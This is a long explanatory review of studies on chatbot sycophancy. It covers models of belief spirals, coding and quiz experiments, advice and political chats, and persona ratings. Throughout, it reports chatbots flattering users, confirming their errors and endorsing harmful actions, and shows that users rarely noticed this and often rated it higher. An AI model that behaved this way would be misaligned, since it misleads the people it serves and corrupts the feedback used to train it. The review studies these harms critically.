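However, the friend in this model never discounts anything, and the measure counts truths the friend fails to learn as well as errors the user passes on. An informed user who has rightly stopped listening to a very sycophantic chatbot has learned nothing about vaccines, so has no knowledge to pass on. Naive users may be certain, but about as many are certain of the falsehood as of the truth, so their average effect on their friends is similar. The result mostly shows that a useless source also leaves users' friends uninformed.

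### How far real users resemble the model

The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its answers, how often honest evidence misleads, and what she said before each reply. A person who has read that chatbots flatter knows only that π is above zero, and may learn no more than that from a real warning. Even the informed user can only estimate how often the chatbot flatters, and she never learns which answers were flattery.

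The modeled user also wants only the truth, whereas some people Shi and colleagues interviewed recognized flattery and liked it. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiraling. Eugene Torres, an accountant, believed he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a mathematical discovery.

Beliefs like theirs don't fit easily into a model with two fixed hypotheses. Such a model can explain how confidence in an idea grows, but not how a conversation about office work leads to the idea of a false universe. Starting users at even odds also makes errors easier. A woman who began 90% sure that vaccines were safe would need 17 more answers pointing to danger than to safety before she was 99% sure they were dangerous, and at first she would suggest that they were dangerous only one time in ten. Chandra and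 colleagues report that a more accurate starting belief lowers all the rates but leaves the pattern the same.

They argue that ideal reasoners set an upper limit on how well people can resist flattery. This is plausible for the informed user, who makes the best possible use of what she sees. It is less convincing for the naive user, who calculates perfectly but treats every answer as new, honest evidence. A stubborn person who pays little attention to chatbots would resist better than she does, and so would someone who notices that the tenth argument repeats the first.

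The models also make each flattering answer depend on what the user has just said. In real conversations, the chatbot's own earlier answers may matter more. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a statistical model to about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. The model fit the data better when it allowed the person and the chatbot to influence each other. But the strongest influence on whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion was its own previous endorsements. Their effect lasted, while the effect of the person's messages faded within a turn or so.

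These were severe cases, mostly from a support group, and the order of messages can't prove what caused what. If the finding holds, though, opening a new conversation could help. In Chandra and colleagues' model it would make no difference, because the user would keep the same belief.

A large experiment seems at first to contradict the models. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive them apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann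 told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared.

They suggest that the ordinary chatbot told people things they had overlooked, and that this outweighed the flattery. This is consistent with the models. When π is low, most simulated users also learn the truth, and the spirals affect a minority over as many as 100 rounds. The experiment measured the average effect of single conversations about unfamiliar tasks, so it provides little evidence about someone who returns to the same suspicion every night. But it counts against applying the simulated rates of delusion to ordinary users.

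### What other sources would change

The user in Chandra and colleagues' model gets information only from the chatbot. If she also read articles that didn't depend on her opinion, and trusted them as much as the chatbot, the effect would be the same as lowering π. Reading one article for every answer from a fully sycophantic chatbot would be like using a chatbot with π = 0.5, which still has a tipping point at 60%. She would need to read more than five articles per answer to remove the tipping point.

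A better source could help more, especially if she consults it early. Suppose a doctor's opinion changes her odds by a factor of 20. If she asks the doctor while she is undecided, her belief that vaccines are dangerous falls from 50% to about 5%. She will then mostly tell the chatbot that vaccines are safe, and it will agree. If she waits until she is 99.2% sure of the danger, the same opinion lowers her belief only to about 87%, and the chatbot would undo that change by giving seven more answers that support the danger than answers that oppose it.

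In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh and colleagues find that genuine outside evidence can reverse a false belief if it is strong enough. Reversing the belief is harder when the chatbot selects true facts to suit the user.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds other people to the model. Each person talks to a chatbot and is also drawn toward the opinions of their contacts. In a simulated network, a few well-connected "teachers" who gradually learned the truth led the majority to abandon a false belief. The model assumes that the teachers ignore everyone else's opinions, so it shows what such people could achieve but not whether real people would do the same.

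Outside sources help only if the user's opinion doesn't shape them too. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people searched for phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", got matching results, and didn't notice that their own wording was the reason. Someone who asks a second chatbot the same leading question may get another flattering answer.

Users can also test the chatbot by asking the same question from opposite sides. Ghosh and colleagues propose doing this in several separate conversations, leaning only slightly toward one side in each. The test works best for people who haven't made up their minds, because someone already convinced has little reason to argue the other side.

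## Experiments on tasks with a right answer

Researchers can most easily measure whether real users notice sycophantic agreement when the task has a right answer. If a chatbot agrees with a user that Napoleon died in June, when he died in May, a user who accepts the answer has missed an error. By contrast, nobody can prove that a chatbot's praise for someone's decision to leave a job was undeserved, so a user who believes it hasn't clearly missed anything. When there is a right answer, researchers can also measure how much the agreement hurt the user's performance and compare that with what the user says about the chatbot.

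Users' ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, researchers challenged several versions of one model on factual questions. Under this pressure, the ordinary version was accurate 59.6% of the time, and a version instructed to agree was accurate 8.7% of the time. Yet people who discussed policy or drafted emails with the two versions rated them similarly for respect, trust and satisfaction. Those tasks had no right answers to expose the difference. The rule-discovery experiment by Batista and Griffiths had a right answer, but it measured whether people discovered the rule and how confident they were, not whether they noticed flattery.

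### Two chatbots and a faulty program

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured both the harm that flattery does and whether users notice it. The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to repair two programs, one that predicted whether people had high incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then spent 10 to 15 minutes on repairs with a chatbot's help. They used a different chatbot for each program and weren't told that the chatbots differed.

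Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before either one answered, a separate, hidden language model with access to the solutions read the student's message and listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. For example, if a student wrote that the income program couldn't be overfitting (memorizing its examples instead of learning general patterns) because it used only six facts about each person, the hidden model would list this as a misconception. The high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs, even flawed ones, and never to hint at a better answer. The low-sycophancy chatbot received the same list without those instructions and tended to correct the student.

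The two chatbots should have given similar answers when a student's question contained no misconception, because there was nothing to correct. To check this, Bo and colleagues had another language model compare the chatbots' answers to 80 mistaken questions and 80 open ones. On the mistaken questions, the model rated the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the low-sycophancy chatbot more accurate 68% of the time. On the open questions, its ratings showed no significant difference in either respect. But a human expert who reviewed a sample of the open questions rated the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating in 63% of cases and the low-sycophancy chatbot more validating in 3%. The students may therefore have had a few more clues than the researchers intended.

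The researchers scored each student's program on a scale where 0% was the original faulty version and 100% was a fully repaired one. Students improved their programs by 49.3% on average with the low-sycophancy chatbot and by 4.8% with the high-sycophancy one, which was not reliably better than no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made the program worse. With only 24 students, the true gap between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 72 percentage points.

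Students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The low-sycophancy chatbot moved their wrong beliefs toward the truth, while the high-sycophancy chatbot had no reliable effect on them. Students asked both chatbots mistaken questions at similar rates and relied on both about equally often. But 47.4% of interactions with the high-sycophancy chatbot involved over-reliance, meaning that students made wrong changes on its advice, compared with 3% for the other. One student, who later said "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," asked about an irrelevant problem, took the chatbot's confirmation as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several exchanges trying to get useless code to run.

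These figures probably exaggerate the harm an ordinary chatbot does. The experiment compared an unusually agreeable chatbot with one that had unusually good information about the student's mistakes, and no students worked without a chatbot. The researchers also encouraged students to start with their own theories, which gave the chatbot more errors to affirm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, seven of the 30 decisions had objectively correct answers. An ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot improved people's accuracy on those by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot.

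### Seven students out of 24

After both tasks, Bo and colleagues asked the students to compare the two chatbots. Seven of the 24 (29%) described a difference related to sycophancy. Three mentioned agreeableness, two said one chatbot reinforced their ideas, and two said it offered few alternatives. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 noticed none.

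Seven out of so few students is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from roughly 15% to 49%. Assigning students to categories also required some judgment. For example, the researchers counted one student as noticing only a difference in tone, though that student also said that the low-sycophancy chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality".

The 29% could be too low for everyday use, because 15 minutes is a short time in which to learn a chatbot's habits. It could also be too high, because these students had two chatbots to compare and an interviewer asking about differences. Many said at first that there were none, then listed some when pressed. The experiment also provides no false-alarm rate. Researchers could estimate one by giving some students two identical chatbots and counting how many described one as more agreeable.

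Two of the seven students who noticed the difference had still made bad changes by following the high-sycophancy chatbot. None of the seven commented on whether the difference had affected their work, so the interviews provide evidence that they noticed it but not that they were aware of its influence.

General awareness doesn't seem to have helped much either. Twelve students told the interviewers that chatbots in everyday life had given them inconsistent answers in order to keep agreeing with them. Going by Bo and colleagues' participant numbers, four of these 12 recognized sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. These numbers are tiny, but Conlon and Schwardmann found something similar in a much larger sample. A chatbot's effect on people's decisions did not differ significantly between those who named flattery or sycophancy as a drawback of AI and those who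 didn't.

The students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. They rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and said that they were more engaged and had improved the program more when they used it. These three differences are weak evidence, because the survey had eight questions and a few such results could arise by chance. Students may also have felt that they improved the program less with the high-sycophancy chatbot because they could see the program's scores on the screen. They had evidence that the repair was going badly, but most did not connect it with the chatbot's agreement.

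A modest difference in ratings could easily go undetected in a sample of 24. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know that the chatbots had different instructions, found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. However, lower ratings alone don't show that they recognized the sycophancy.

A chatbot can also get lower ratings for being right. In Bo and colleagues' study, the low-sycophancy chatbot correctly told a student that the income program was overfitting. The student rejected the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

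### Blaming the prompt and distrusting the tone

Many students noticed that the chatbots' answers differed but thought their own prompts had caused the difference. One believed they had done worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Both explanations resemble the folk theory that a chatbot mirrors its prompt.

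These students were partly right. The two chatbots behaved alike when users didn't state a mistaken belief, so an open question would have brought a better answer. But the low-sycophancy chatbot received questions containing mistaken beliefs just as often, and it corrected them. The students also blamed themselves for leading with their own theories, which the researchers had encouraged them to do.

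The difficulty of the task probably made the agreement harder to see. One student who was absorbed in the repairs said that people stuck in their heads follow "the same path and don't notice".

Three students said they treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign in everyday use because they associated it with poor answers. One said the agreement made them skeptical of the answers and that they would prefer a rude chatbot. Yet none of the three was among the seven who recognized sycophancy in the experiment.

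Tone is an unreliable guide to sycophancy because a friendly answer can still correct the user. In an example from Bo and colleagues, the low-sycophancy chatbot calls the student's idea great and then corrects the misconceptions in it. Someone who distrusted every cheerful opening would wrongly flag this answer and miss a sober one that confirmed an error. Two other students liked a friendly tone because it encouraged them to ask questions.

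### An earlier experiment in which trust fell

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) seems to contradict these results. In the experiment, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. They gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but not for the other two. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to affirm whatever the user said, with praise and enthusiasm, and never to express doubt.

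In the standard group, 47 of 50 people (94%) used the chatbot and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) in the sycophantic group. Trust, measured by a questionnaire before and after the task, rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic group, but by less than one point on every item of the five-point scale.

Carro also showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, trust fell significantly among people who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). This suggests that being able to check the answers mattered but doesn't prove it, because two groups that barely differ can produce one significant result and one nonsignificant one.

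Some people recognized the sycophancy without seeing the correct answers. Sixteen participants who never saw them used the sycophantic chatbot throughout and stuck to what it said. Yet 15 of them reported that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

Following this chatbot usually meant keeping their own first guess, so their behavior may be less contradictory than it looks. Someone who guessed June might doubt the chatbot's confirmation but still answer June for lack of a better idea. The 58% is therefore a doubtful measure of trust.

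Several differences between the two experiments could explain why Carro's participants noticed so much more than Bo and colleagues' students. Carro's chatbot flattered people blatantly, and Carro names its exaggerated agreement as the study's main limitation. The results also exclude 70 people, some because the chatbot had failed to flatter them as instructed. Many participants also had a clue, because the prompt Carro gave them told the chatbot to take their beliefs into account. Some blamed this prompt or the custom chatbot for the odd behavior and said they would keep using the standard ChatGPT.

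The tasks also differed. A person who guesses the month of Napoleon's death knows it is a guess, so enthusiastic confirmation seems suspicious. The students in Bo and colleagues' study had theories that seemed reasonable to them, and the high-sycophancy chatbot supported those theories with explanations and working code. The two sets of results are compatible if people notice crude agreement with a guess far more often than detailed agreement with something they already believe.

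### What seeing the correct answer changes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, more directly tested the effect of seeing the answers. Their chatbot was instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not the participant agreed, so it was not sycophantic. But the experiments show how people learn, or fail to learn, that a chatbot is unreliable.

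Psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They were right about half the time. Each student then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot and could change their answer after each conversation. For the first four questions, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. It agreed with the student's original answer on two of the four, so students couldn't judge its accuracy from agreement alone. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers measured how often it changed students' minds.

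In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the chatbot argued for the correct answer about half the time. In the third, which had 420 participants, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

| Student's view of the fifth question | Saw correct answers to earlier questions | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been right | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been wrong |
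|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount a chatbot that had always been wrong, though not completely. Students who didn't see the answers were persuaded about as often by a chatbot that had misled them four times as by one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in the last row could be due to chance.

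Feedback also made confident students easier to mislead. A chatbot persuaded 67% of them of a falsehood when they could see its record of correct answers, compared with 38% when they couldn't. Users could likewise come to trust a chatbot that is usually right, and so believe it when it sometimes repeats their own mistakes.

In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, students still had some sense of the chatbot's accuracy. Asked to rate how often it had been wrong on a seven-point scale, students whose chatbot had always been right gave it 3.0, and those whose chatbot had always been wrong gave it 4.0. This suspicion didn't make them harder to persuade. Even the students who saw the answers couldn't tell why the chatbot was wrong. They thought it about equally likely that it had made honest errors and that it had instructions to mislead them.

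Jones and colleagues also found that flattering the student was the chatbot strategy most strongly associated with successful persuasion, although this association doesn't establish that the flattery caused the persuasion.

Chatbot users seldom get such prompt and clear feedback unless they test the chatbot on things they already know, as some Reddit users in the study by Noshin and colleagues did.

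### Whether knowing the subject helps

Bo and colleagues tested whether students' knowledge of machine learning or their use of chatbots predicted who noticed the sycophancy, and found no significant relationship. But only seven students had noticed it, and the analysis estimated the effects of several factors, so it could have missed even a large effect.

The high-sycophancy chatbot seemed to do less damage to the accuracy of people's beliefs if they used chatbots frequently, though the size of this benefit is very uncertain. Frequent users may have habits that protect them, such as asking for alternatives, whether or not they recognize sycophancy.

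One of the seven students who noticed a difference found one chatbot more agreeable but couldn't tell whether the chatbots in the experiment had given any wrong information. The student said that wrong information is easy to identify for someone who knows the field well.

The experiments by Jones and colleagues offer some evidence that knowledge helps people resist some false arguments. The first conversation was always about a question on which the student felt confident. The chatbot persuaded students 84% of the time when they were wrong and it argued for the truth, but 57% of the time when they were right and it argued for a falsehood. On questions about which students were unsure, it was just as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood as for the truth.

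Studies of education find that beginners have trouble spotting a chatbot's mistakes. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), people took an online science and technology lesson with a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. Most struggled to detect the errors despite having reading materials and the internet. According to Stevens News, learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. Some checked the chatbot's answers against what they already knew, which works poorly for a beginner. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, also attribute such failures to too much trust, mental overload and a focus on short-term gains.

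These errors had nothing to do with the learners' opinions. Users who check a chatbot's answer against what they know should be even less likely to catch sycophantic agreement, because the answer repeats their own mistake. Experts are better protected mainly because they make fewer mistakes for the chatbot to repeat. An expert who is confidently wrong may have no more reason than a beginner to question an answer that agrees with them.

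Beginners are also likely to receive worse advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items in survival problems, first alone and then with a chatbot. People whose initial rankings were poorer got poorer advice because the chatbot tended to repeat their errors, which hurt their final rankings.

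## Experiments on personal advice and opinions

There is no answer key for a chatbot's opinion on a family quarrel, so researchers who study personal advice and opinions give people chatbots with different instructions. They then compare what those people believe, what they intend to do and how they rate the chatbot.

The best-known example is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They measured how often chatbots side with the user, then ran three experiments on how this affects people.

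### How often chatbots approve

The researchers tested 11 models on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. All 2,000 were posts whose writers had been voted in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying an old supervisor's signature onto some work.

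On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This apparently means percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined. On the advice requests, people approved 39% of the time and the models about 48 percentage points more often. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit writers and approved of 47% of the harmful actions.

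These rates include only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and took no explicit side on the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, models still approved more often than people when the researchers counted the other answers in different ways. The zero for the Reddit posts reflects how the researchers chose them, and any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the crowd would have scored higher.

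A chatbot's approval can be hard to notice in its wording. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model never told the user that they were right, but it replied that these actions, "while unconventional," seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

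### Approval and disapproval in a quarrel

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. Readers had blamed the writer in each, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Participants read an answer that either approved of their behavior or agreed with the Reddit readers.

In the third experiment, participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

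Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. The table shows how much the ratings of people who received approval differed from those of people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like answer | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
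| Imagined quarrel, answer labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The approving answers also made people less likely to apologize or admit fault in messages to the other person in the quarrel. 50% of those who had received approval did so, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. One possible reason is that the approving chatbot in the live chats rarely mentioned the other person's point of view.

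A warm style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Some of the students Bo and colleagues interviewed treated an upbeat tone as a warning sign, but watching for tone wouldn't protect them from a dry answer that took their side.

In the imagined quarrels with varied styles and in the live chats, people rated their trust in the approving chatbot 6% to 9% higher than their trust in one that blamed them, and their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. But in the live chats, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to blame participants even though nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and they had good reason to trust it less.

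The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain, people often took neutral answers as approval. Without that condition, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from approval making people feel right and how much came from disapproval making them feel wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly object that the comparison doesn't show how the chatbot affected people compared with deciding without AI.

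Later work suggests that the disapproval may account for part of the difference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from feeling right and wanting to apologize, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the later result is a reason not to attribute the figures in the table to flattery alone.

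### Labeling the answer as AI

The second experiment in the *Science* paper also tested whether people resist flattery better when they know a machine produced it. The researchers told half of the participants that the answer came from a person and half that it came from an AI, though an AI had written all the answers.

On the seven-point scale, people rated the quality of answers labeled as human 0.64 points higher than that of answers labeled as AI, and rated their likelihood of returning to the source 0.67 points higher. They also trusted the supposed human more, especially morally. But the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of approval on either.

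Lower trust in the source therefore didn't noticeably protect people. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern among students, who suspected that a chatbot was often wrong but were just as easy to persuade. However, the label told people only who had written the answer, not that it might be flattering, so the experiment doesn't show what a warning about sycophancy would do.

### Whether the chatbot seemed objective

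Some participants in these experiments described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", or said it had given an honest assessment. People who see a chatbot this way may treat its approval as an independent opinion.

The evidence on how often participants called the AI objective, fair or unbiased comes from the earlier version of the paper, which covers two of the three experiments. Participants wrote down their impressions after reading an answer or talking to the chatbot, and the researchers used GPT-4o to mark the responses that described the AI this way. It marked 7% of responses about the sycophantic chatbot and 8% of those about the other one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

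Retellings have made this finding stronger. Stanford University reported that participants called both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, which suggested that they could not distinguish them. The blog post *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2026) went further, stating that participants couldn't tell the difference and that both kinds felt equally neutral to them.

The reflections don't support such a strong claim. More than nine in ten didn't mention objectivity, and GPT-4o would have put "it just agreed with everything I said" in the same category as a comment on an unrelated topic. The percentages could have been the same even if every participant had recognized the flattery, as long as few of them wrote about objectivity. The researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory.

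Participants in the second experiment also rated how objective the adviser seemed. Among those who gave higher ratings, approval had a larger effect on how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. This fits the prediction that people who see a chatbot as a neutral machine will miss the most flattery. But the influence could also run the other way, because people who find an answer convincing may conclude that the adviser is objective.

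Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, said in an interview with Stanford University that users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic."

This is plausible, and the experiments show that the chatbot's answers can affect people's judgments. But the questionnaires covered trust, quality, feeling right and similar matters, not whether the chatbot had changed the person's mind. Some participants may have known that it had. Jurafsky's distinction also leaves out whether people recognize flattery when it happens. If they don't, they have little reason to wonder whether it influenced them.

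### Which political chatbots seem biased

Political conversations provide more direct evidence because researchers can ask participants whether a chatbot seems biased. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, according to PsyPost, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with one of three versions of GPT-4o or discussed cats and dogs with a fourth. Of the three gun control versions, one had no special instructions, one affirmed the person's views, and one questioned them. In the second experiment, people discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5.

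People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side, either with the user or against them. The sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain.

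People apparently judged bias by whether the chatbot agreed with them. A supporter and an opponent of gun control could each hear one-sided arguments for their own view and conclude that the chatbot was fair. If they swapped transcripts, both would probably decide that it was biased.

Someone who uses disagreement as the sign of bias can do worse than guessing. In a hypothetical example, a person who flags 20% of sycophantic answers as biased and 60% of the others has a sensitivity, d′, of z(20%) − z(60%), or about −1.1. A negative d′ means that the person can tell the two kinds of answer apart but labels them the wrong way around. Rathje and colleagues, however, asked about bias rather than sycophancy, and their participants were right to call the disagreeable chatbots biased but mistakenly excused the ones that agreed with them.

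To separate the effects of facts and validation, the third experiment had some chatbots give facts about the topic and others simply validate or disagree with the person. One-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. As in the rule-discovery experiment, watching for compliments would therefore offer little protection.

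These effects on attitudes came from chatbots with special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann summarize the political experiments as finding no effect of standard models.

### Praise and agreement apart

Flattering chatbots usually both praise people and agree with them. To find out which of these makes people suspicious, Sun and Wang had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two versions then shifted toward that opinion, for example by mentioning only the risks to someone worried about safety, while the other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one version used compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other used a neutral, professional style.

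Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, based on whether its messages felt artificial or insincere and whether it was pretending in order to please its users. They used a seven-point scale, with higher scores meaning more authentic.

| Style | Shifted to the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it also used compliments, but more authentic and more trustworthy when its style was neutral. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but suspect a motive when several appear together.

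The comments people wrote afterward fit this explanation. Among those whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed skepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". The four groups averaged 56 people, so nearly half of this group may have noticed the sycophancy and mentioned it without being asked. That would be a high rate, though Sun and Wang had deliberately made the chatbots very different from one another.

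Some people whose chatbot agreed without praise took the agreement as a compliment to their reasoning. One noticed that the chatbot was agreeing but mistakenly credited their own arguments rather than its programming, saying, "I think I was making good points". Another thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its position if the user had valid arguments, which is true, but this chatbot had instructions to adjust whatever the arguments were.

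People may also check balanced answers more carefully than sycophantic ones. Participants whose chatbot kept presenting both sides reported being more irritated and searching more for flaws in its answers than those whose chatbot came around to their view.

The differences in authenticity were small (about half a point or less), and the evidence that praise changed the effect of agreement was modest (p = 0.033). Participants also saw less difference between the chatbots than intended. When asked whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, they gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 7 to the versions that had and 4.01 to the versions that hadn't. This suggests that people often missed real adjustments or suspected ones that hadn't happened.

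Ratings of how complimentary and friendly the chatbot was differed even less, at 4.97 for the versions with compliments and 4.81 for the neutral ones. Sun and Wang report this difference as statistically significant, but their published margins of error are too large for that. The praise may therefore have been less noticeable than its wording suggests, so it is harder to be sure that praise caused the suspicion.

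The chatbots didn't significantly change opinions about self-driving cars overall, and most people moved by no more than a point. Among people who started with a definite opinion, 72.9% of those who talked to the neutral, agreeing version kept or strengthened it, the highest share of the four groups. But this figure includes people whose opinion stayed the same, so it doesn't show that the chatbot's neutral agreement made views more extreme.

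### Four versions of one assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Naveed and Fain, used four personas created from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona looked for reasons to support the user but could gently raise concerns, and the hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default persona had no special instructions, so the study can show whether people rate ordinary sycophancy differently from an exaggerated kind.

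The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. In one test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question. In another, each persona judged the same conflict twice, once from each party's side, and the researchers counted how often it cleared both parties of blame. Then 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day workweek, with one persona and rated that persona on five-point scales. The last two columns show how much higher people rated each persona than the objective one.

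| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Cleared both sides | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate persona got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it less than the default one. Ratings did not differ significantly between the default and the two sycophantic personas. Companies can use ratings to train chatbots, but these ratings did not reflect that one persona had abandoned most of its correct answers under pressure.

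Naveed and Fain stress that people did not knowingly choose wrong answers, since the discussions did not test accuracy. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed modest differences in ratings. It also cannot show whether people disliked the objective persona for disagreeing or for how it disagreed, because the instructions changed both.

People's confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the default persona. This may help explain the low ratings, although a drop in confidence can be a sign that a discussion was useful.

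In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after getting feedback from one of the personas. One email complained to a shop about the wrong headphones, and the other to a property manager about noisy neighbors. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between personas. Flattery may do little harm in simple tasks like these.

### Three weeks of advice

Most of these experiments involved a single sitting, but Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks as part of five studies published in May 2026. About a quarter of the participants used no AI. The others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which people might be about to do something unwise, so uncritical support could do harm.

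The researchers' neutral chatbot makes the comparison fairer than one between approval and blame. They built it by giving GPT-4o no instructions to take a side, then using a second step to remove any validating language from its responses.

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

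The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to how participants compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. The neutral group felt more understood by those people than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. In another of the five studies, after a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and they felt less need to discuss the matter further.

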